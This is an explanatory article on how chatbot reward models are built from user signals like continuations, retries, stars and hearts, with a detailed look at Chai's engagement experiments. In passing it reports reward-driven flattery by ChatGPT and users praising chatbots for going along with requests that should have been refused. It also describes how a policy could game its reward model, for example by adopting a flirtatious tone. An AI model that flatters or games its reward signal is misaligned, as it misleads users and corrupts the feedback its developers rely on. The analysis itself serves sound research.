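# Reward models trained on chatbot user feedback: what they learn and how they fail at ranking replies

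## How user feedback becomes a reward model, and how the model is used

A reward model is a program that reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score, a number meant to measure how good the reply is. Chatbot developers need one because training requires judgements on far more replies than people could read. They usually start from a language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies, replace the part that outputs words with one that outputs a number, and adjust the model until its scores fit a set of human judgements. Paid annotators traditionally provide these judgements, and the whole practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

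A company with a popular chatbot has a second source of judgements in its record of what users do, such as whether they keep talking or leave, ask for another version of a reply, tap a heart or press thumbs-down. A user signal is any recorded action that a company treats as a sign of approval or disapproval, and a user-signal model is a reward model that predicts one. The company behind the role-play app Chai built such models early on, and Meta has built them for its assistant and its character chatbots. The practice has gone wrong in public at least once. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that OpenAI partly blamed a period of flattery by ChatGPT in 2025 on a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

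### From the screen to a training example

Suppose a Chai user is playing a stowaway and the chatbot a ship's captain. The user writes that the stowaway has crept out of the hold, and asks where the ship is going. The policy (the chatbot model that writes the replies) writes a few lines in which the captain laughs, hands over some bread and names a port. The app shows the reply and records what happens next.

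*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai uses that record. Each chatbot reply gets its own row, which holds the conversation so far, the reply, the turn number, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a new version, and a star rating if the user gave one. The dataset has 50 million rows. Logged replies are replies like these, which users saw and which have their feedback attached.

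A row still needs a label, and someone has to choose the rule that produces it. Chai tried three:

- Under the continuation rule, a reply gets label 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. In a chat of N turns, reply number i therefore gets a 1 when N − i ≥ K.
- Under the retry rule, a reply gets 0 if the user asked for another version and 1 if not.
- Under the star rule, a reply gets 1 if its rating reached some threshold, such as three stars out of four.

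Suppose the stowaway's chat lasts six turns, the captain names the port in the third, and K is 2. The first four replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0, even though the user answered the fifth. The third reply gets a 1 because the user kept chatting, although nobody judged the reply itself. If the user had pressed retry on it and continued with the new version, the retry rule would have marked the original as a failure.

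Each training example consists of a conversation, a reply and a label. Systems differ in how much of the conversation they include. Chai settled on the last 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes up to ten earlier turns in its model of heart reactions on Meta's assistant. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's character-chatbot team, also puts the character's written instructions before the conversation history.

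### The signals and their other causes

Companies read each signal as a verdict on the reply. Each also has causes that have little to do with the reply.

- Continuing the chat. Nie and colleagues count a further message within ten minutes. A user may stop because the train has arrived, or because the app is slow: when Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay, average conversation length fell by 3%, and two seconds cost 6%.
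- Retrying. A user who liked the captain's answer may press the button anyway, to see how else the scene could go.
- Star ratings. Chai asks for one on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings are the full four stars. Some of those are probably the quickest way to get the request off the screen.
- Thumbs up or down. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumb when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a good question earns nothing. Users also tend to tap at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night.
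- Heart reactions. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, and Han and colleagues observe that the heart is often a warm way of closing the conversation.
- Written complaints and other follow-up messages. The complaint may concern something several turns back. Praise is no safer: Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users praising chatbots for going along with requests that the chatbots should have refused.

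Written feedback also has to be sorted into approval and disapproval before it can serve as a label, and the program that sorts it can make mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model wrote 6,506 user reactions, each meant to convey a particular attitude, and then classified them. It misclassified about half of the polite complaints and the sarcasm as approval.

A missing reaction is also ambiguous. A heart model treats every reply without a heart as a 0, though nearly all of those replies drew no reaction at all. Frik and colleagues compared the feedback tools of 32 products and found that many of the tools were hard to discover and unclearly worded, so a user may not rate a reply simply because they never found the button.

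### Users against paid annotators

The attraction of user feedback is its price, which is next to nothing once the app is running. By comparison, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions, then deliveries come weekly for about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. User feedback is also far more plentiful. Irvine and colleagues compare their 50 million rows with the tens of thousands of replies that annotators typically rank for one system.

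Another argument for user feedback is that annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote, so a model trained on their work learns the researchers' idea of a good reply. Han and colleagues argue that this idea can differ from what ordinary users want, and that user signals are a closer measure of what they want. Frik and colleagues more cautiously call user feedback "potentially more representative". Their caution seems right, because hearts and thumbs come only from users who tap them, and under Chai's scheme a user with a two-hundred-turn chat contributes a hundred times as many rows as one who gave up after the second reply.

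Annotators compare replies more carefully than users do. They follow instructions and read two replies to the same message side by side. The company also controls which pairs they see. Nie and colleagues discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model does not just learn to favour long or emoji-filled replies. They base their reward mainly on annotators' preferences and use user signals as a supplement, because those signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

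Annotators' labels are biased too. Lambert lists biases towards wordiness, certain formatting and flattery. He also raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, since people may reward agreement with themselves. A vendor can give the two jobs to different people, but user signals always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

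### Two ways to train

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is badly off. The appropriate loss depends on the data. User signals provide unpaired data, which consists of single labelled replies from different conversations, while annotators provide paired data by comparing two replies to the same message.

For single labelled replies the standard loss is binary cross-entropy, which both Meta teams use for their user-signal models:

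loss = −[ s · ln p + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p) ], where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here u is the raw score that the model returns for the conversation x and the reply y. The second formula converts u into p, the predicted probability that the user gives the signal. The label s is 1 if the user gave it and 0 if not, and ln is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero, because either s or 1 − s is zero.

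Suppose the model returns u = 0.85 for the captain's reply. Then p, the predicted chance that the user continues, is about 0.70. If the user continued, the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If the user left, it is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. Training adjusts the weights so that the model scores such a reply a little higher next time if the user continued, and a little lower if the user left.

For a preferred and a rejected reply, developers use the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. The model supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of item i beating item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, as Lambert does, turns that fraction into a function of the difference between the scores:

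P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_c − r_r))), and loss = −ln P

Here r_c is the score of the reply the annotator chose, and r_r is the score of the one the annotator rejected. Both replies follow the same conversation. If the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, P is about 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the lower-scoring reply, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

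The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so this training doesn't make scores comparable across conversations. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for prompts their chatbot handled badly. They first picked the prompts with the lowest average scores and got four times too many role-play and romance prompts, because longer conversations get lower scores overall. They then switched to the prompts where scores varied most between replies.

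### Checking the reward model

Accuracy is useless for rare signals. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a model that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reply that got the signal scores higher than a randomly chosen reply that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two hearted replies score 0.6 and 0.3, and three others score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hearted reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common hearts are, so it stays comparable when the rate changes from month to month.

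The two replies in an AUROC pairing generally come from different conversations. Pairwise accuracy instead uses pairs of replies to the same message. It is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that a person preferred. As with AUROC, random guessing gives 50%.

The highest pairwise accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how much people agree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and tested one kind of reward model before and after training. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. Measured against the label of one randomly picked annotator, accuracy was 59% before training and between 59% and 60% after it, because single labels were too noisy to show the improvement.

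### What the finished model is for

The mildest use is testing a new chatbot before users see it. The developer has the old and new versions answer a fixed set of prompts, then compares their average scores or calculates a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the new version's reply to the old one's on the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means no difference. The judge may be a person or a reward model. AUROC and pairwise accuracy measure how well the reward model performs, while a win rate measures how well the chatbot performs, though errors in a reward model used as the judge also affect the win rate. Nie and colleagues compute the win rate with two models, one that scores each reply alone and one that reads both replies together, and they keep the test conversations out of the training data. Candidates that pass go on to an A/B test, a live experiment in which users randomly get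 one of two versions and the company compares the two groups' behaviour.

Best-of-N uses the reward model while users are chatting. The policy drafts N replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the app shows only the one with the highest score. If four drafts of the captain's answer score 0.31, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.55, the user sees the second. The policy does not change, so the company can switch the method off at any time, but doubling N doubles the cost of generating replies. Chai settled on N = 4.

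Rejection sampling uses the same draft-and-score step to choose examples for fine-tuning the policy. Nie and colleagues have a model write several replies to each of their users' prompts, and the reward model scores them. They add the best reply and its prompt to the training set if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The policy then learns to imitate those replies. Because this training changes the policy itself, the reward model's effect lasts even when it is no longer used to filter replies.

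Lambert shows how the selection method changes the result, using an example with five prompts and four replies to each. Taking the best reply per prompt gives five examples with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best replies overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. The second method compares scores across conversations, but Bradley–Terry training does not make those scores comparable. A fixed score threshold has the same weakness.

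Reinforcement learning goes furthest. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, over thousands of rounds. Nie and colleagues feed in fixed stretches of past conversation and score only the reply that comes next, so the training never plays a conversation through to its end. Left alone, this process can drag the policy far from the sensible model it started as. The usual brake is a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart), which makes the quantity to maximise

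r(x, y) − λ · KL, where KL is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over replies the policy writes

In this formula, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained writes reply y in conversation x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a reply scores 0.9 and the policy is four times as likely to write it as the starting model was, then with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, and the reply is worth 0.76.

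Lambert derives the policy that would do best under this rule. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A smaller λ therefore favors high-scoring replies more strongly. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring reply ends up about seven times as likely as the other with λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with λ = 0.1. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but changing λ shifts the results in the same direction.

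Han and colleagues combine these methods to train a chatbot to earn hearts. They draw four replies per prompt, update the policy towards the best one, and apply a KL penalty.

In all of these uses, the reward model scores replies that no user has reacted to yet. Distribution shift is a difference between these replies and the ones in the model's training data. Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a policy for a reward model's score after what the score is meant to measure has stopped improving.

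## Why a model that predicts feedback may still rank replies badly

Choosing among four drafts of the captain's answer means comparing replies to one message. A user-signal model learns from single replies scattered over a great many conversations, and it can predict their labels fairly well without being any good at that comparison. The reason is easier to see with the score written as a sum of two parts:

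r(x, y) = b(x) + a(x, y)

Here b(x) is the average score of the replies the policy might write in conversation x, and a(x, y) is how far reply y scores above or below that average. Every draft of the captain's answer has the same b(x), so b(x) has no effect on best-of-N, pairwise accuracy or the Bradley–Terry loss. It affects AUROC, which mostly compares replies from different conversations. It also affects binary cross-entropy, because knowing which conversations attract likes improves the predictions.

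Suppose half the chats on an app are romantic role-play and half are homework help, and users like 12% of role-play replies and 2% of homework replies. A model that recognises only the type of chat would score every role-play reply 0.12 and every homework reply 0.02. In a sample of 100 replies of each type, users would like 14 of the 200 replies and not the other 186, which gives 14 × 186 = 2,604 pairs of one liked and one unliked reply.

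- In 12 × 98 = 1,176 pairs the liked reply comes from role-play and the unliked one from homework, so the liked reply scores higher.
- In 2 × 88 = 176 pairs it is the other way round, and the liked reply scores lower.
- In the other 1,252 pairs both replies come from the same type of chat. They tie, and a tie counts as half.

The AUROC is (1,176 + 626) / 2,604, or about 0.69. But the model scores two drafts of the same homework answer at 0.02 each, so it can only choose between them at random, and its pairwise accuracy is 50%. Training still favours this model over one that predicts 7% for every reply, because its average cross-entropy loss is lower (0.232 against 0.254).

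In real data, feedback varies with the type of conversation. Han and colleagues note that hearts on Meta's assistant cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, so some of their heart model's AUROC of 0.85 may come from recognising such chats. Nie and colleagues found that their own models used conversation type as a shortcut for predicting feedback. This shortcut could also do harm in training, because a reward model reads the conversation and the reply as one text and may infer the type of chat partly from the reply. A policy could then raise its score by making its replies resemble companionship chat, for example by answering homework questions in a flirtatious tone.

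### How much of a score belongs to the conversation

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the scores of six published reward models vary between prompts, using HelpSteer2, a public dataset of prompts with human-rated replies. Differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings of the same replies. A high score from one of these models therefore depends heavily on which prompt the reply answers.

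b(x) can still help with rejection sampling across many prompts, even though it does nothing for best-of-N. In HelpSteer, an older dataset whose human ratings do differ between prompts, the same researchers subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated replies. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But when they pooled all the replies and kept the top 30% by score, subtracting the average made the kept replies less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

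A model can also rank replies better within prompts but select lower-rated replies from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The version without it ranked replies within prompts slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the replies it selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points lower.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how the split affects best-of-N selection. The language model GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all replies, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the stored reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its choices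 closed 21% of the gap in average quality between picking at random and always picking the best reply.

Some of that weakness is specific to language models used as judges. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied in two thirds of cases. A reward model that returns a decimal number rarely produces ties. When GPT-5 instead compared two replies directly, ties nearly disappeared. On a two-reply version of the task, direct comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%.

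Landesberg also found that adding one deliberately bad reply per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge had become no better at separating the good replies. The same problem applies to any reward model, so a company that tests its model on easy pairs will get a score that overstates how well the model ranks good replies.

### Training on one reply per conversation

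Han and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether a classifier trained on unpaired data can rank replies. They took Anthropic's Helpful dataset, in which each conversation comes with a preferred and a rejected reply, and randomly discarded one reply from each pair. They labeled the remaining reply 1 if it was preferred and 0 if it was rejected, then trained a classifier on these single replies with binary cross-entropy. They also trained two models on the full pairs, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with cross-entropy. All three models then ranked pairs from the test set.

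The Bradley–Terry model did best. The classifier trained on single replies had only about 3% lower pairwise accuracy, and the gap shrank with more training data, becoming marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

This is good evidence that the format is not a major obstacle, since a model can learn to rank replies to the same message without seeing two of them together.

It is much weaker evidence about real feedback. Random discarding gives every conversation a 50% chance of a positive label, whatever the conversation is about. In the app above, this would be like users liking half of the role-play replies and half of the homework replies. A model that recognised only the type of chat would then have an AUROC of 0.5, and it could reduce the loss only by learning something about the replies. With the real rates of 12% and 2%, a model can again reduce the loss by recognising the type of chat. The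 test labels were also unusually clean, because they came from people who had compared both replies, and half of them were positive, whereas hearts are rare. The 3% drop is probably close to the smallest that unpaired data can cause.

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that labels can depend on the conversation: a chatbot that writes well and codes badly will get its thumbs-up on writing prompts and its thumbs-down on coding prompts. To imitate this, they took most of the approved replies from one set of tasks and most of the rejected replies from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both an approved and a rejected reply. When only a quarter of prompts had both, ordinary training made the chatbot worse than it was at the start on the tasks that supplied most of the rejected replies.

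Their correction weights each thumbs-down example by its prompt type's share of the thumbs-up examples, divided by that type's share of the thumbs-down examples. In the app above, role-play makes up 86% of the liked replies and 47% of the unliked ones, so an unliked role-play reply gets a weight of 0.86 / 0.47, or about 1.8. An unliked homework reply gets 0.14 / 0.53, or about 0.26. After weighting, role-play makes up 86% of both groups, so the type of chat no longer predicts the label. With this correction, the chatbot stayed above its starting point on both sets of tasks. Jung and colleagues trained the policy directly and measured its win rates, so their result is only indirect evidence of how well a separate reward model would rank replies.

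Real user feedback can produce a decent ranker. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on single replies, each labelled by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. They dropped most replies that got no clear verdict from the user. On a test of human choices between two replies, their larger model agreed with people 62.5% of the time. Eight reward models trained mostly on paired data scored between 59.2% and 64.6% on the same test.

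### Replies from a newer policy

Even a model that ranks logged replies well has to score replies unlike the ones in its logs. The most obvious reason is that the chatbot has changed since. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a 2026 paper of that title, sets out how this magnifies errors. Let e be the reward model's score minus the reply's true quality. Then

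average of e over the new policy's replies = average of w · e over the logged replies

where w is the probability of a conversation and reply under the new policy divided by their probability in the logs.

Suppose 99% of logged replies are of ordinary length, and the reward model overrates them by 0.01. The other 1% are very long, and it overrates those by 0.5. The average error on the logs is only about 0.015. If very long replies grow to 40% of what the chatbot writes, the average error rises to 0.206, about fourteen times as large. Training the chatbot on the reward model's scores tends to cause this kind of growth, because it makes high-scoring replies more common and overrated replies score high. If the trained chatbot also writes replies that had no chance of appearing in the logs, the reward model's accuracy on the logs doesn't guarantee any accuracy on those replies.

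*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as this same shift and uses the weights to correct it. As the policy changes, the method retrains the reward model on its original data, giving more weight to replies that the current policy is likely to write. Retraining after every few policy updates improved results on summarisation and chat. The method requires the probability of each logged reply under the policy that wrote it. A company whose logs mix many versions of a chatbot would have to keep those versions or record the probability when each reply is generated.

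How far accuracy falls depends on what changes. It can fall sharply when the subject changes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), two kinds of reward model reached 97% to 98% on test pairs like those in the maths dataset RewardMATH, but only 52% to 56% on pairs from other domains. Accuracy can also fall with time alone. Nie and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate on later data.

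The leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on its predecessor. This drop is harder to interpret. Unfamiliar prompts could explain it, since most were previously unreleased, but the benchmark also has harder subjects and four replies per prompt instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

Malik and colleagues' training experiments provide more evidence about shift. Benchmark scores tracked best-of-N results well, but in reinforcement learning a high-scoring reward model could produce a poor chatbot if it had been built from a different family of language models than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 poorly predicted which reward model would improve a policy, and recommends testing on prompts close to those used in training.

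A reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model estimated whether a small language model's answers were correct as that model was trained. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's AUROC was 0.956, and the gap between reward and actual correctness stayed flat. Those answers had an answer key, and what makes an answer correct doesn't change with the policy. Whether a user taps a heart depends on tone, habit and mood, so there is less reason to expect a model that predicts hearts to stay as accurate. Even with an answer key, only part of the improvement in the reward carried over to the policy, because the training algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

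### Who reacts, and to what

Logged labels also depend on whether the user reacts at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of copying a reply to the clipboard. People copy factual answers they like, but seldom copy conversational replies, even ones they enjoy. In the paper's model, a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also disposed to act on it, so the chance of a copy is p × t, where p is the chance of liking the reply and t is the chance of being disposed to act.

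Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the conversational replies they like. They then copy 30% of all factual answers and 1.2% of all conversational replies. A classifier that treats every uncopied reply as a failure will rate factual answers 25 times as highly, even though users like both kinds equally often.

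If t depends only on the conversation, the distortion mostly goes into b(x) and doesn't change rankings. It does change them when t differs between two replies to the same message, such as a clarifying question and a direct answer. The classifier then learns to prefer the reply that prompts a tap. It serves people who never tap even worse, because every reply they enjoyed is recorded as a failure.

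As a remedy, Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate p and another to estimate t, and count each uncopied reply as partly liked. The share is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt), which is 43% for an uncopied factual answer in the example and 60% for an uncopied conversational reply. They tested the method on three datasets with known ratings by hiding most of the positive labels. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, up from 12%, and on a safety dataset it explained 79%, up from 55%.

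The method's guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are right. This is hard to check in a real app, because a 60% chance of liking a reply with a 2% chance of acting produces the same number of copies as a 2% chance of liking it with a 60% chance of acting. In the experiments, the researchers simulated users' silence, so they had the true answers to compare against.

### Logs that the ranker has already filtered

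A reward model in live use also changes the data used to train the next one. With best-of-4, users see only the top-ranked draft, so the other three get no feedback. Suppose 20% of drafts are short, and the reward model wrongly ranks short drafts last. A user sees a short reply only when all four drafts are short, which happens 0.2⁴ of the time, or 16 times in 10,000. The next reward model has almost no short replies to learn from, so it may well repeat the mistake.

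The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the reward model wrongly ranks short drafts first, users see a short reply whenever at least one of the four drafts is short, which happens 59% of the time. The new logs then contain many short replies, along with users' reactions to them. Retraining on new logs is therefore better at finding replies the old model overrated than replies it underrated.

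Reweighting can't make up for missing feedback on replies that users never saw. To collect some, a company can show a randomly chosen draft in a small fraction of chats and train on those chats, but some of the replies users get will be worse.

### Letting users compare two replies

Side-by-side votes remove several of these problems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a message, sees replies from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The same person judges both replies to the same message, so b(x) cancels out. The vote also shows which reply was worse, which a heart can't show. An ordinary chat app can't ask for such a vote at every turn without spoiling the conversation. A retry leaves two replies to one message in the logs, but the user asked for the second only after seeing the first, so the two aren't compared on equal terms.

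Votes still come only from people who choose to vote, on replies from whichever chatbots the site offers at the time. They also reflect taste, since a voter may prefer the longer or better-formatted reply without checking whether it is right. A reward model trained to predict these preferences can learn to favor the same replies. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of reward models, Athene-RM-8B predicted human choices best, at 64.6%. On a test designed to catch models that rely on style and length, it chose the correct reply 89.8% of the time at the easy level and 51.4% at the hard one. Peng and colleagues' own model scored 69.7% at the hard level. They suggest that users in ordinary conversations complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

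A developer who has only single ratings might convert them into comparisons, so that a reply with four stars beats a reply to the same message with two. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators both rated and compared the same pairs of replies. The difference in ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). But annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, and subtracting the ratings loses those preferences. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings were "comparatively lackluster".

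Single ratings worked well as training data when used as ratings. A model trained to predict the helpfulness rating scored 93.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on the real comparisons. Training the ratings model further on comparisons, with a final adjustment, raised the score to 94.1.

An app's star ratings would probably be less useful for ranking replies. These annotators saw both replies when rating each one, while an app user rates a reply without seeing the alternative. The researchers also collected several judgements of each pair and discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. A company can't filter its logs that way when only one user saw the reply.

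## Chai: choosing among four replies with a model of user engagement

On Chai, people chat with AI characters who play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In March 2023 the company published the first detailed public account of how a role-play app trains a reward model on its users' behaviour. The chatbot is now outdated, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small fraction of the size of current models. The tests are less dated, because Irvine and colleagues tried their reward models on live users, randomly assigning thousands of people to each version. One test ran for thirty days, long enough to see whether the replies that kept people talking also made them more likely to return to the app.

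### The chatbot and its filter

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The researchers found that ordinary dialogue datasets made it bland. For the reward models, they tried GPT-2, an older language model, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and RoBERTa, a model built to read text rather than write it. RoBERTa lengthened conversations by at most 3%, compared with 9% for the smallest GPT-2, which was trained on a similar amount of data. In an unfinished note in the paper, the researchers suggest that GPT-2 did better because its architecture resembles the chatbot's.

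Chai trained its reward models on 50 million logged replies, using the continuation, retry or star label. For the star label, it tried thresholds of two, three and four stars. The continuation label counts a reply as good if at least K more user messages follow. In a chat of N turns, the printed formula puts reply N − K + 1 in both the good and bad classes, but the text makes clear that it belongs in the bad class. None of the labels uses the content of the user's next message, which other systems have since used as a signal.

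Chai Research explains the choice on its blog. The team doubted that any single measure could define an engaging reply, so they looked for signs of a bad one. The app was serving 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, rewrote 3% by hand and rated 1%. A rewrite usually meant that the user had already retried several times and was fed up. The average conversation had about 11 replies, so only about 9% of replies were the last in their conversation, and retries gave Chai more than twice as many bad examples as endings did.

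### How the tests measured length

In the standard test, Chai randomly assigned one group of users to the plain chatbot and another to the same chatbot with a reward model choosing the best of four drafts. It then compared the groups' average conversation length over the next twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Users differ by time of day and time of year, so Chai compared only groups tested at the same time.

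All four drafts answer the same message, so a reward model whose scores depended only on the type of conversation would not help choose between them. Irvine and colleagues report neither AUROC nor pairwise accuracy, but the longer average conversation is direct evidence that the model ranked drafts better than chance. It doesn't show which features of the drafts affected their scores. A crude preference, such as one for longer replies, could also have lengthened conversations, and the paper doesn't examine which drafts the model selected.

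Of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can change the average a lot, the researchers averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This means that a conversation is excluded once it grows past 100, which can lower the average. Suppose five conversations have 10, 20, 40, 60 and 95 messages, for an average of 45. If the longest grows to 105, the average of the other four is 32.5, although no conversation got shorter. A reward model that kept the app's most engaged users talking could therefore score worse on this measure.

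Free users could send only 70 messages a day, and the data contain a spike in conversations ending at exactly that limit. The continuation label marks the last replies before the limit as bad, though the user may have wanted to continue.

### What made conversations longer

With 12 million rows of training data, the reward model trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.87%, and the one trained on the retry label lengthened them by 20.59%. Irvine and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is expected, since the continuation label is very close to what the test measured.

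Adding data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each tenfold increase in data added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in length, with no sign of levelling off. A tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5.0 points, but going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters added nothing.

Part of the improvement from adding data has another cause. At 8 million rows the gain jumped by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to showing the reward model the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges. But when they tested context length separately, 256 tokens beat 128 by only 2.65%, and 512 were no better than 256. Something else may have changed at the same time, since a figure caption also mentions changes to the label.

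Generating more drafts also lengthened conversations, by 6.90% with eight drafts and 13.62% with sixteen, compared with four. Chai stayed with four because more drafts would cost more and make users wait longer. The 6% loss from a two-second delay would cancel most of the gain from eight drafts.

The paper has the letter X in place of two numbers, the margin of error for sixteen drafts and the gain from setting K to 2 instead of 1. The abstract reports conversations "up to 70%" longer, which matches none of the individual results, although multiplying the gains from 12 million rows and sixteen drafts would give about 71%. The paper also reports "millions of daily users", which is hard to reconcile with the figure of over 500,000 in Dataconomy's *What is Chaiverse* (2024) a year later. Nobody seems to have checked the text closely, but none of this undermines the randomised comparisons.

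The researchers also tested the reward model on Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J with a different writing style. Without the reward model, conversations with Pygmalion were 16.40% longer than conversations with Chai's chatbot. With the small reward model added, conversations were 36.87% longer for Chai's chatbot and 54.33% longer for Pygmalion than with Chai's chatbot alone. The reward model therefore lengthened conversations with Pygmalion by about 33%, nearly as much as it did for Chai's chatbot.

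That is encouraging evidence about distribution shift, though the shift was mild. The two chatbots shared a base model, and Chai Research says it drew its training data from several types of chatbot.

The Pygmalion test also shows how much results vary between tests. In an earlier test, the same small reward model lengthened conversations with Chai's chatbot by 27.95% (±1.29 points). In the Pygmalion test, the gain was 36.87% (±2.89 points). The difference is far larger than these margins allow for, and the researchers don't explain it. Small differences between results from separate tests therefore mean little.

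### The thirty-day test

Chai's ultimate goal was retention, the share of new users who are still using the app some time after joining. Chai Research counts a user as retained if they send at least one message on day 30. Measuring this takes a month, and a bad chatbot will annoy users throughout, so the company used conversation length as a quick substitute. It normally tested a reward model for retention only if the model had beaten the previous best on conversation length.

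In this test, Irvine and colleagues gave each new user one of four versions for thirty days. One version had no reward model. The other three used the smallest GPT-2 as the reward model, trained to predict that the conversation would continue, that the user would not retry the reply, or both. The table shows the changes relative to the version without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
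|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would ordinarily be there on day 30, a 30.3% improvement means about 13%.

The reward model trained on the continuation label produced by far the longest conversations but retained the fewest users of the three. Under its usual rule, Chai would have kept that model without testing the other two for retention. Conversation length was still somewhat useful, because all three models beat the plain chatbot on both measures, but it failed as a guide for choosing among them.

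Retention was 12.6 points higher with the retry label than with the continuation label. This gap is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real, though it comes from a single experiment. The combined label's 5.6-point lead over the retry label is within the margin. Adding retries to the label therefore probably helped, but it is less clear whether continuation adds anything to retries.

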